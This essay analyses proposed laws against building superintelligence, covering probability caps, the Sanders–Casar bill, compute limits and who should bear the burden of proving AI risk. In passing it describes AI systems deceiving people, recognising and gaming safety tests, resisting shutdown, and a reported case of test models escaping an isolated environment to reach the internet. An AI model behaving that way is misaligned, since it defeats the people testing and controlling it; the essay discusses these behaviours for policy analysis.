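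### Are rough numbers better than none?

Defenders of numerical estimates can accept most of these problems. Anyone who allows a model's release accepts some risk, and refusing to state a number doesn't reduce that risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching, though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing also has consequences.

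Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probabilities on similar grounds in 2011, despite their doubts about proving extreme reliability. They knew respected engineers who thought that putting numbers on design faults encouraged self-deception. But those engineers also claimed that some working practices made systems safer, which is itself a claim about how often accidents happen. Littlewood and Strigini counted it as a benefit if a calculation showed little reason to be confident in a system.

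A rough estimate can be enough to enforce a cap if the whole range of plausible values falls on one side of the cap. For a small model that is less capable than systems already in wide use, the whole range may fall below the cap. Frontier models are harder to judge because the range is more likely to include the cap.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries discussed whether numerical limits could carry over to AI. According to the OECD, participants thought this would be hard because frontier systems are new, keep changing and have so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start working on numerical limits for AI, but it doesn't show that they are ready to be enforced. Nuclear engineers could also collect failure rates for pumps and valves,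 but nobody has found equivalent parts in an AI model.

The participants also warned that a precise-looking number can hide a value judgement. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, thinks numerical risk tiers would help people compare risks with benefits, but says the benefits are also still hard to estimate.

A probability estimate can improve a decision without determining it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose estimate exceeds a threshold could have to notify the regulator or run more tests. If the estimate is wrong, the usual result is a delay or a missed warning. Under a binding cap, the same mistake could block a harmless model or make a dangerous one legal.

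### Which risks can support a cap now?

An official method for calculating risk, like the Dutch one for hazardous plants, would make any cap legally clear, but the cap would protect people only if the method could distinguish dangerous decisions from safe ones. By that test, the evidence supports caps on some frequent, limited harms, but not on the catastrophes people worry about most.

| Risk | Best available evidence | Could it support a cap now? |
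|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to specified kinds of request | Millions of trials | Yes, for requests like those tested |
| Added losses from ordinary cybercrime | Loss estimates, incident records and simulated attacks | Perhaps a provisional cap, with an official method and a wide safety margin |
| A biological attack | Tests of what a model can do, and expert judgement | No |
| Loss of control over an advanced AI system | Expert judgement, and tests that a model may recognise | No |

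Even for cyberattacks, the better evidence is about the total cost of many crimes. An attack that shut down a country's electricity for a month would be a different kind of event, with few comparable cases. A provisional cap on ordinary losses would have to exclude such an attack, or assessors would have to add a guess that could outweigh the rest of the calculation.

Better evidence could make some risks easier to estimate. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. This would help to test models of misuse risk, because terrorists and criminals usually fail many times before they succeed. It would help less with loss of control if a capable system behaved well until it had a real chance of escaping human control, because there might be few near misses to record.

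## What would a law against building superintelligence prohibit?

A ban on building superintelligence would have to describe what people may not build, in terms clear enough for developers to follow and courts to apply. It would not require anyone to estimate the probability of losing control of an AI system.

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence only outlines what it would prohibit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Statement's introduction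 describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

People who draft a statute have to settle who would enforce the prohibition and at what point in a project a company would break it, which the signatories did not have to do.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

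*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that combines a ban, a pause and a licensing system. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

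Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

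The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The pause would therefore apply even to new models on the scale of GPT-4, which came out more than three years ago, in March 2023.

Anyone who tried to violate or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The sponsors' summary gives the same maximum penalties for building superintelligence and for training a harmless model above the compute limit during the pause. A judge could choose a lighter sentence, but a statute that followed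 Duff and Marshall would treat the two as separate offences.

Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, but it would have to go through the whole legislative process again because bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends.

### Does matching human ability count?

The sponsors' summary of 3 September describes superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains.

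Suppose assessors compare three systems with ordinary professionals on 100 kinds of mental work:

- System A is better at 40, equal at 35 and worse at 25.
- System B is better at 60, equal at 30 and worse at 10.
- System C is far better than any living expert at 99.

| Definition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range (3 September) | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
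| Exceeds people across most domains (23 September) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks (the Statement) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The result for System B also depends on which people the assessors compare it with. It might beat an ordinary professional at 60 kinds of work but the best specialist at only 15. Neither of the sponsors' descriptions specifies whether "human" means an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the field. The Statement's "all humans" is clearer.

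The sponsors may never have meant to ban systems that only match people. On the same day as the "match or exceed" summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually means AI that can equal people across most mental work. If Astra did qualify, the summary's definition would have covered a model that was already released. The technology blogger Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no system on the market meets the bill's definition. That claim is easier to defend under the wording of 23 September than under the summary's.

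The earlier summary also covers a system that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This would stop a developer from building a superintelligence, switching off a few abilities and claiming that the result is legal. But assessors would then have to judge what a system could do after modification as well as what it can do now. A modification that takes an expert team a week may be easy for a large company and impossible for almost anyone else.

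### Systems that could disempower humanity

Both versions also cover a sufficiently dangerous system, even if it does not outperform people in most domains. The summary of 3 September covers a system able to carry out a plan to disempower humanity, and counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way to do so. The release of 23 September adds the destruction of humanity and leaves out "undermining". That omission matters because a system that spread false election results might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

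Ganglani thinks the danger test could cover a narrow model that is good at designing pathogens but not much else. That is a fair reading of the later press release, which refers to "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". But according to Stan, the bill itself requires that the system be able to plan and carry out the destruction. A pathogen-design tool that needed people to make and release the pathogen would probably fall outside that wording.

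The danger test is a capability threshold, not a probability cap. A system able to overthrow a government would be illegal even if it had never misbehaved and its developer kept it in a sealed laboratory. Somebody still has to judge how dangerous each system is, so for a developer trying to comply, this part of the ban is a matter of judgment, like the duty to drive carefully.

That judgement would be particularly hard to make in a criminal trial. Suppose a company builds a system that scores well on tests of hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. Expert witnesses are evenly split on whether it could disempower humanity if it tried, and testing this directly would be too dangerous. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so the company would probably be acquitted.

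The department could deny the system approval on weaker evidence than a conviction would require, so in practice the licensing part of the bill might stop a larger number of dangerous systems than the ban would.

### Which warning signs would the law cover?

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

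Reports differ on how the bill would treat systems with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on them, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. A company could keep selling a system that the department was watching, but it would have to withdraw or change one that the law banned.

A ban on all of these abilities could outlaw many systems, including a chatbot that can bluff in a card game, because it can deceive humans. Fewer systems would be illegal if the law applied only to those that tend to deceive people without being asked, but officials would need tests that a system couldn't recognise as tests.

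Self-modification is also hard to define. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Ganglani points out that a program already does a weak form of this when it automatically adjusts the settings of a training run. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions does a slightly stronger form. If the law covered only systems that worked with no human input, a company could avoid the ban by having an engineer press a button between rounds.

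*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, takes a similar approach. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of their environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ControlAI's rule would probably have made those models illegal long before anyone called them superintelligent, which its supporters could reasonably count as an advantage.

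### Can a ban on a result act in time?

A ban on creating a superintelligence forbids a result. Unless the law also covers earlier steps, nobody breaks it until a superintelligence exists. The law against murder also forbids a result, but murderers usually know what they are trying to do, and the courts are still there to try them afterward. An AI developer may not know that a training run will produce a superintelligence until the run is nearly over, and by then the system might be able to resist being shut down.

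The department's power to supervise the destruction of superintelligence comes late for the same reason. Officials would use it only after the ban had failed, on a system that might be able to disempower humanity.

One solution is to punish attempts, as the bill would. American courts generally convict someone of an attempt only if she intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Prosecutors could prove intent more easily if a company had publicly announced a plan to build superintelligence. But after the law passed, the company's lawyers would tell it to describe the project as a better research assistant, and its engineers could continue the same work.

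Another solution is to forbid or license things that officials can check earlier.

| What the law refers to | When officials could first check it |
|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Before the run starts |
| A precursor, such as the ability to help design a weapon | During training, by testing unfinished versions |
| Better performance than people in most domains | Late in training, or afterwards |
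| The ability to disempower humanity | Perhaps only after the system has tried |

The pause and the approval of development plans could stop a project before training begins, and the precursor rules could stop it partway through. Without them, the ban on superintelligence would depend mostly on developers correctly predicting what they were about to build and being honest about it.

### How much computing power is too much?

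A limit on training compute can take effect before a dangerous system exists. It is also a true rule, because the developer and the regulator can both compare the number of operations used in training with the limit in the statute. Proposed limits vary widely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 operations. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill on testing AI defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

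To compare these limits, suppose a company has 10,000 chips, and each completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Text | Limit on training compute | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban | 3 days |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause, then licensing | 29 days |
| Senate testing bill | 10^26 | Government testing | 290 days |
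| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Ban | 8 years |

The strictest proposed ban sets its compute limit at one-thousandth of the loosest ban's. The people proposing these limits don't know how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, so their choice of limit depends partly on how large a safety margin they want. A lower limit is less likely to miss a dangerous system but forbids more harmless ones.

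All of these limits prohibit some harmless work. A meteorological office that used 2 × 10^25 operations on a weather model would have to stop under the Sanders–Casar pause if the law counted only operations. The department could exempt weather models, but each exemption would require someone to judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

Compute limits also miss some of the systems the law is meant to prohibit, and they miss more over time. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a law that limits training runs to 10^25 operations would allow a system that would take about 8 × 10^26 operations to train today, about 80 times the limit.

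Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by also restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. That would keep the compute limit effective for longer, but it would require officials to decide which research is dangerous. A paper on training smaller models cheaply might help both a hospital and someone trying to build a superintelligence below the limit.

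A developer can also make a model more capable after its main training run, so the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this later training. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which anyone may run a system to 10^20 operations a second, about the combined speed of 250,000 of the chips in the example. Otherwise, a company could comply with the training limit but run enormous numbers of copies at once.

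Enforcing any of these limits requires finding the chips. The MIRI draft would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used type of AI chip. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would take about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so even the largest unmonitored cluster would be too slow to matter much on its own, though someone could still hide several and combine their work.

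### What does Europe already ban?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans conduct that lawmakers could describe directly. Companies may not collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the bans also cover AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material.

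Inspectors can look for most of the practices that Article 5 bans without predicting what an AI system might do next year. For example, they can ask where a company got its database of faces, or what the software in a call centre measures. Article 5 doesn't ban any system simply for being too capable.

Parts of it still require a judgement about harm. A manipulative technique, for example, is illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But regulators can interview people who have used the system, and each decision makes the next one easier. A regulator judging whether a system could disempower humanity would have no earlier cases to compare it with.

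The penalties also differ greatly. Ganglani contrasts the European Act's maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with the American penalties of prison and the forced closure of a company. A large AI developer could pay the fine and survive. The American penalties would deter more people, but they also make unclear definitions more harmful, because an engineer who risks 20 years in prison has good reason to avoid legal research that resembles the forbidden kind.

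### What do critics of the bill want instead?

Some people who worry about superintelligence don't support the bill. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement on AI between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

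Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of their foreign rivals and the pause lasts 18 months. If the rivals keep working at the same speed, they will catch up after nine months and be nine months ahead when the pause ends. The law would then have changed who builds superintelligence without preventing anyone from building it. Trump described the stakes this way when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

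The sponsors answer that the United States would also seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls. Foreign developers would slow down too if they depend on American chips or learn by copying American models. But the pause would begin before anyone knew how well these measures worked. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, although those two governments could take longer to agree than developers take to build superintelligence.

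Supporters can also deny that the first country to build a superintelligence would win anything, since the builder's nationality won't matter much if nobody can control the system. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. How much someone values a nine-month lead will depend on whether they expect the builder to stay in control.

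Critics who care more about lost benefits object that the pause would stop work on new general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, which might be the most useful ones for medical research. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using smaller models for medicine.

### What would end the ban?

The Sanders–Casar ban specifies no conditions for lifting it. "Permanent" in an American statute means that the ban lasts until Congress repeals it, which Congress could do for any reason by passing an ordinary law.

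The condition for lifting the bill's pause concerns the regulator rather than the technology. An administration that opposed the pause could fill the department's posts quickly and write weak rules. One that supported it could leave some posts empty, and Congress could keep them empty by refusing to fund them. Any of this could happen without new evidence about whether AI was safe.

The first phase of ControlAI's plan instead sets a fixed period, aiming to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while governments set up institutions to manage the technology. A fixed period is easy to apply, but 20 years might be too short to learn how to control a superintelligence, or longer than necessary.

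The Statement's condition of scientific consensus comes closest to asking whether superintelligence would be safe. It also brings back the risk judgement that the ban was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer proposes to build a superintelligence, and 100 scientists estimate the chance that it would cause a catastrophe:

- 60 put the chance below one in 10,000.
- 30 put it between one in 10,000 and one in 100.
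- 10 put it above one in 100.

If "safely" means a chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000, then 60% of the scientists think the project is safe. If it means a chance below one in 100, then 90% do. A law that defined broad consensus as 80% agreement would keep the ban under the first definition and lift it under the second. To apply the condition, officials would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the same decision lawmakers face when they set a probability cap.

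They would also have to decide whose opinions count. Many of the people who know most about frontier systems work for companies that want to build the next ones. Excluding them would remove a conflict of interest but also lose a lot of expertise.

The Statement's condition of strong public support is no easier to apply. Officials might measure support by an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in the legislature, and these could produce different results. People might also support a project because scientists had told them it was safe, in which case their support would add little independent protection. But the condition would let people reject a superintelligence they believed was safe, perhaps because they didn't want to live in a world run by machines.

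Scientists would have to reach their consensus without testing a superintelligence, since the ban would stop anyone from building one. They could study less capable systems and look for a theory that predicts how more capable ones behave. If the theory held up each time developers built a slightly more capable system within the legal limit, confidence in it could reasonably grow, but it would still be untested on a superintelligence.

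## Who must prove how large the risk is?

Scientists may never agree on how dangerous a superintelligence would be, because they can't test one, but a regulator or court still has to decide whether a project may go ahead. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under a probability cap, who carries that burden can therefore matter more than where the statute sets the cap.

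### One cap, four cases

Suppose a law forbids any training run with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The law could make the developer prove that a run's risk is below the cap, or make the regulator prove that it is above.

If people can estimate the risk well, it makes little difference who has the burden of proof. Suppose every competent assessor puts the risk of a run between one in ten million and one in five million, and the cap is higher than that. The developer can prove that the risk is below the cap, and the regulator can't prove that it is above, so the run is lawful whoever has the burden.

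If the evidence is so thin that assessors can defend any figure from one in ten million (a tenth of the cap) to one in a hundred (10,000 times the cap), nobody can prove whether the run's risk is above or below the cap. The party with the burden of proof therefore loses.

| | Developer must prove the risk is below the cap | Regulator must prove the risk is above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| People can estimate the risk | Lawful if the estimate is below the cap | Lawful if the estimate is below the cap |
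| Nobody can estimate the risk | Unlawful | Lawful |

Changing the number wouldn't help much. A cap 1,000 times looser, at one in 1,000, would still fall inside the range, and both results in the bottom row would stay the same.

If the developer must prove that the risk is below the cap, the cap works like a conduct ban on every run whose risk nobody can estimate, though the developer can escape it by producing better evidence, whereas a ban lasts until somebody lifts it. If the regulator must prove that the risk is above the cap, the cap has no effect until the estimates improve.

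The burden of proof also affects who pays for better risk estimates. Suppose a training run is worth $10 billion to the developer, and a $50 million research programme could narrow the range of estimates. A developer that has to prove safety has a good reason to fund the research. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer is already allowed to proceed, so the research could only hurt its position. The regulator would then have to do the research, with less access to the model and the company's records.

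### How strong must the proof be?

The law must also specify how sure the decision-maker has to be. The range from one in ten million to one in a hundred covers five tenfold steps. Suppose an assessor thinks the true risk is equally likely to fall in each step. One step is below the cap and four are above it, so there is an 80% chance the run breaks the law.

American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. The regulator would win under that test even if it had the burden of proof. If the law required 95% certainty, neither side could meet that standard, and the side with the burden would again lose.

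But the 80% figure depends on giving each step equal weight. An expert for the developer could put 60% of the weight on the lowest step, and then the run would probably be lawful. If no evidence favours either weighting, neither side has proved its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

### The Benzene case

American law has put the burden of proof on both sides at different times. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that also occurs in petrol. Researchers had linked high exposures to leukaemia, partly through studies of Turkish shoemakers who had worked in air with 150 to 650 parts of benzene per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, wanted to lower the legal limit from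 10 parts per million to 1, but it had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

OSHA relied on a general policy on carcinogens. It presumed that no level of exposure was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA declined to rely on this estimate, saying that it had to choose the most protective limit because no level of exposure was safe and nobody could calculate the benefits of a lower limit precisely.

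The justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five agreed that "safe" doesn't mean free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. Three of those four also said that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. (The fifth thought that Congress had given the agency too much power.)

The three justices said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be "significant", but that a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The industry's own upper estimate works out at one in 90,000 per worker per year, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. That is close to the second example, so OSHA might have had a decent case if it had accepted the figure and called it significant.

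The decision therefore didn't require OSHA to calculate an exact probability. The three justices would also have let it use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, thought this helped little. He wrote that where the evidence was inadequate, the agency would have to wait for deaths or "deceive the public" with a meaningless finding. OSHA eventually estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, more than nine years after its first attempt.

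The justices on the other side also had reason to worry that OSHA could impose huge costs on almost any industry for little benefit if a mere possibility of harm were enough to justify a rule. Government researchers had listed 2,415 substances that might cause cancer at work. An AI regulator would have similar power if it could restrict any model that posed some conceivable risk of catastrophe.

In American administrative proceedings, the side that asks for a rule or order normally has the burden of proof, but Congress can change this. Pesticide makers, for example, have to prove that their products are still safe. If an AI statute let an agency restrict dangerous training runs but didn't mention proof, the agency would probably have the burden, as OSHA does. Requiring developers to apply for a licence would put them in a position more like that of pesticide makers.

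### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, Congress put the burden of proof on companies that wanted to add a substance to food. Officials could approve an additive only if the data established that it would be safe. Under the law's Delaney Clause, officials could not treat an additive as safe if they found that it caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960.

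Arthur Flemming, the health secretary at the time, defended the clause by saying that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of something that caused cancer. He thought scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer, but had no reliable basis for deciding how much of it to allow.

By the 1980s, scientists were willing to estimate the risk from small doses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA wanted to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had faced risks that high, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers, and the orange dye would have had about a one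 in 80 chance of causing even one.

The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the approvals in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the court accepted that the risks were trivial but concluded "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. Once the FDA had found that the dyes caused cancer in animals, it had to ban them.

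The judges noticed that this could make people less safe. The law allowed small risks of other kinds, so a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one in 20 million lifetime risk of cancer might replace it with a toxic one that was twice as dangerous. But the judges could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, thought people could manage without a few lipstick colors, and expected to change the law themselves if the science improved. The second reason doesn't apply to advanced AI, which could be far more valuable than a cosmetic dye.

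In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to four pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed their residues in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products. It later found that they caused cancer, but kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. According to GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, the EPA generally called a risk negligible if the added lifetime risk was one in a million or lower. The judges ruled that only Congress could create an exception for negligible risks.

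After the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 1993, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had run the EPA, objected that farmers might switch to more harmful pesticides. The rule also didn't cover raw food, so a farmer could legally use a pesticide on a fresh tomato but not on one going to a cannery.

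In 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and let the EPA allow a residue in raw or processed food only if it found a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The EPA now has to judge how large the risk is, but it can't allow a residue if nobody can show that it is safe. A cap that puts the burden of proof on the developer has the same result.

The Delaney Clause still covers colourings. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA said the cancers arose through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans, but the clause required it to revoke approval anyway. The agency had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990, but acted on food only 35 years later, after campaigners filed a petition. Even a rule that leaves officials no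 discretion can therefore depend on somebody pressing them to apply it.

### Could an AI law copy the Delaney Clause?

Under the Delaney Clause, officials did not have to estimate how much cancer an additive would cause, but they still needed evidence that it could cause cancer. Regulators call this a finding of *hazard*, meaning that something can cause harm. *Risk* also depends on how likely the harm is.

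An AI law could use the same approach for some dangers. It might forbid releasing any model that tests show could guide a beginner through making a lethal pathogen. Officials would need the test results, but not estimates of how many terrorists there are or how likely they are to succeed.

A finding of hazard is harder to define for loss of control. Researchers could use smaller models roughly as toxicologists use rats. If a small model tried to disable its own off switch in a simulation, officials might treat this as evidence of hazard in larger models built the same way. The developer could reply that the behaviour wouldn't carry over to the larger model, just as the FDA believed that the effect of Red No. 3 in rats didn't carry over to people. A model might also pass the test because it detected that it was being tested.

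A hazard rule on its own also allows everything that officials haven't yet found to be hazardous. Food law avoids this by requiring evidence that every new additive is safe, even if no one suspects it causes cancer. An AI law with only a hazard rule would permit a new kind of system until a test showed it was dangerous, and with a superintelligence that could be too late.

### Tegmark's case for making companies prove safety

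Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies should have to produce evidence that powerful systems are safe before releasing them. In late 2025 he debated whether to ban superintelligence with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Much of the debate, recorded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, was about who should have to prove what.

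Tegmark wants something like the FDA for AI. A company would give independent experts a quantified account of a system's harms and benefits, and could release the system only if they were satisfied. The law would list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and the company would have to show that its system was unlikely enough to cause them. The law therefore wouldn't have to define superintelligence. Requirements would be light for translation software and much stricter for more powerful systems. He said he would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government.

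Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Nobody foresaw the harm, including the manufacturer, so a law that required regulators to explain in advance how a drug might hurt people would not have prevented it. Tegmark wrongly said that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is around 10,000 worldwide, very few of them American. The true history supports his argument better, because the United States avoided most of the harm when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

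He also claimed that American law requires a company to show, before it starts building a reactor, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. That number is a target rather than a legal limit, as are the NRC's other safety goals. He argued more broadly that society can learn from its mistakes with cars and fire, but not with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence, where one mistake is too many.

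Tegmark expects that no company could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years for one. His proposal would therefore ban superintelligence for now, without using the word "ban". He accepts that a developer should not be allowed to proceed if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Ball's objections

Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about turbine blades and other parts, not for proof that its plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write an equivalent list for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that he wanted figures, such as the average number of hours a plane flies before something fails, rather than proof of perfect safety. That answer is fair in principle, but no developer can currently produce such a figure for loss of control.

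Ball was more worried about what the regulator would do with its power. He imagined asking the nine Supreme Court justices to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expected the justices to approve a good model. He doubted that a real agency would keep to that question, because industries and professions that stood to lose from AI would press it to consider job losses too. He thought a panel that included their representatives might block a model that was good for nearly everyone.

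He also thought that regulators lock in old assumptions. He argued that the FDA's large clinical trials suit diseases that are the same in everybody, but cancer varies so much that many patients may need personalised treatments.

Ball would rather let companies release products, have courts deal with the harm, and base standards on experience. He agreed that lawsuits don't work for disasters whose damages no company could pay. He preferred to address those with controls outside the model, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening could stop some biological attacks but would do little about a system that escaped human control by other means.

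His view of the burden of proof is nearly the opposite of Tegmark's. He thinks that anyone who wants a new system of advance approval has to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that supporters of one for AI haven't done so. He also points out that researchers may need to build at least parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If a ban allowed only one approved group to do this, that group would have a dangerous monopoly.

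### Where do they part?

The host, Liron Shapira, attributed the disagreement to the two men's different estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. Tegmark said that without regulation, the chance of losing control of superintelligence was greater than 90%. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot because he didn't consider the question serious.

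For illustration, suppose each man's figure covers ten years and is spread evenly over 200 major decisions a year. Ball's estimate is then one in 20 million per decision, and Tegmark's is about one in 870. For an official who found both credible, the range would run from below the one in a million cap to above it, so whether any of those projects was lawful would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

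Different estimates of the risk don't explain the whole disagreement. Someone could think a catastrophe is quite likely and still agree with Ball that an agency would be captured by the industries around it or hand the technology to a monopoly.

Tegmark and Ball also differ over how much evidence should shift the burden of proof. Tegmark would make a company prove its system safe once some credible experts thought it might cause harm. Ball wants to see a clear path from something a model can do to a particular kind of damage. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he wasn't convinced that the next models would be much more dangerous. After OpenAI released o1, a model that could reason through problems step by step, he decided that AI-assisted cyberattacks and pandemics had become more plausible, and supported SB 53 in 2025.

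A law could use this kind of evidence to divide the burden of proof. The regulator would first have to show that a model had a dangerous ability, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards kept the risk low enough. This would spare developers of ordinary software an impossible demand for proof. The approach would work better for pathogens than for loss of control, because Ball says he hasn't seen a convincing account of how AI would cause human extinction, and Tegmark thinks waiting for one could be fatal.

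### Does a safety case set a level of risk?

In September 2026, OpenAI called for requiring developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This would put the burden of proof on developers earlier than Tegmark's proposal, which applies before release. A model can be dangerous while still in training, so a rule about release could come too late.

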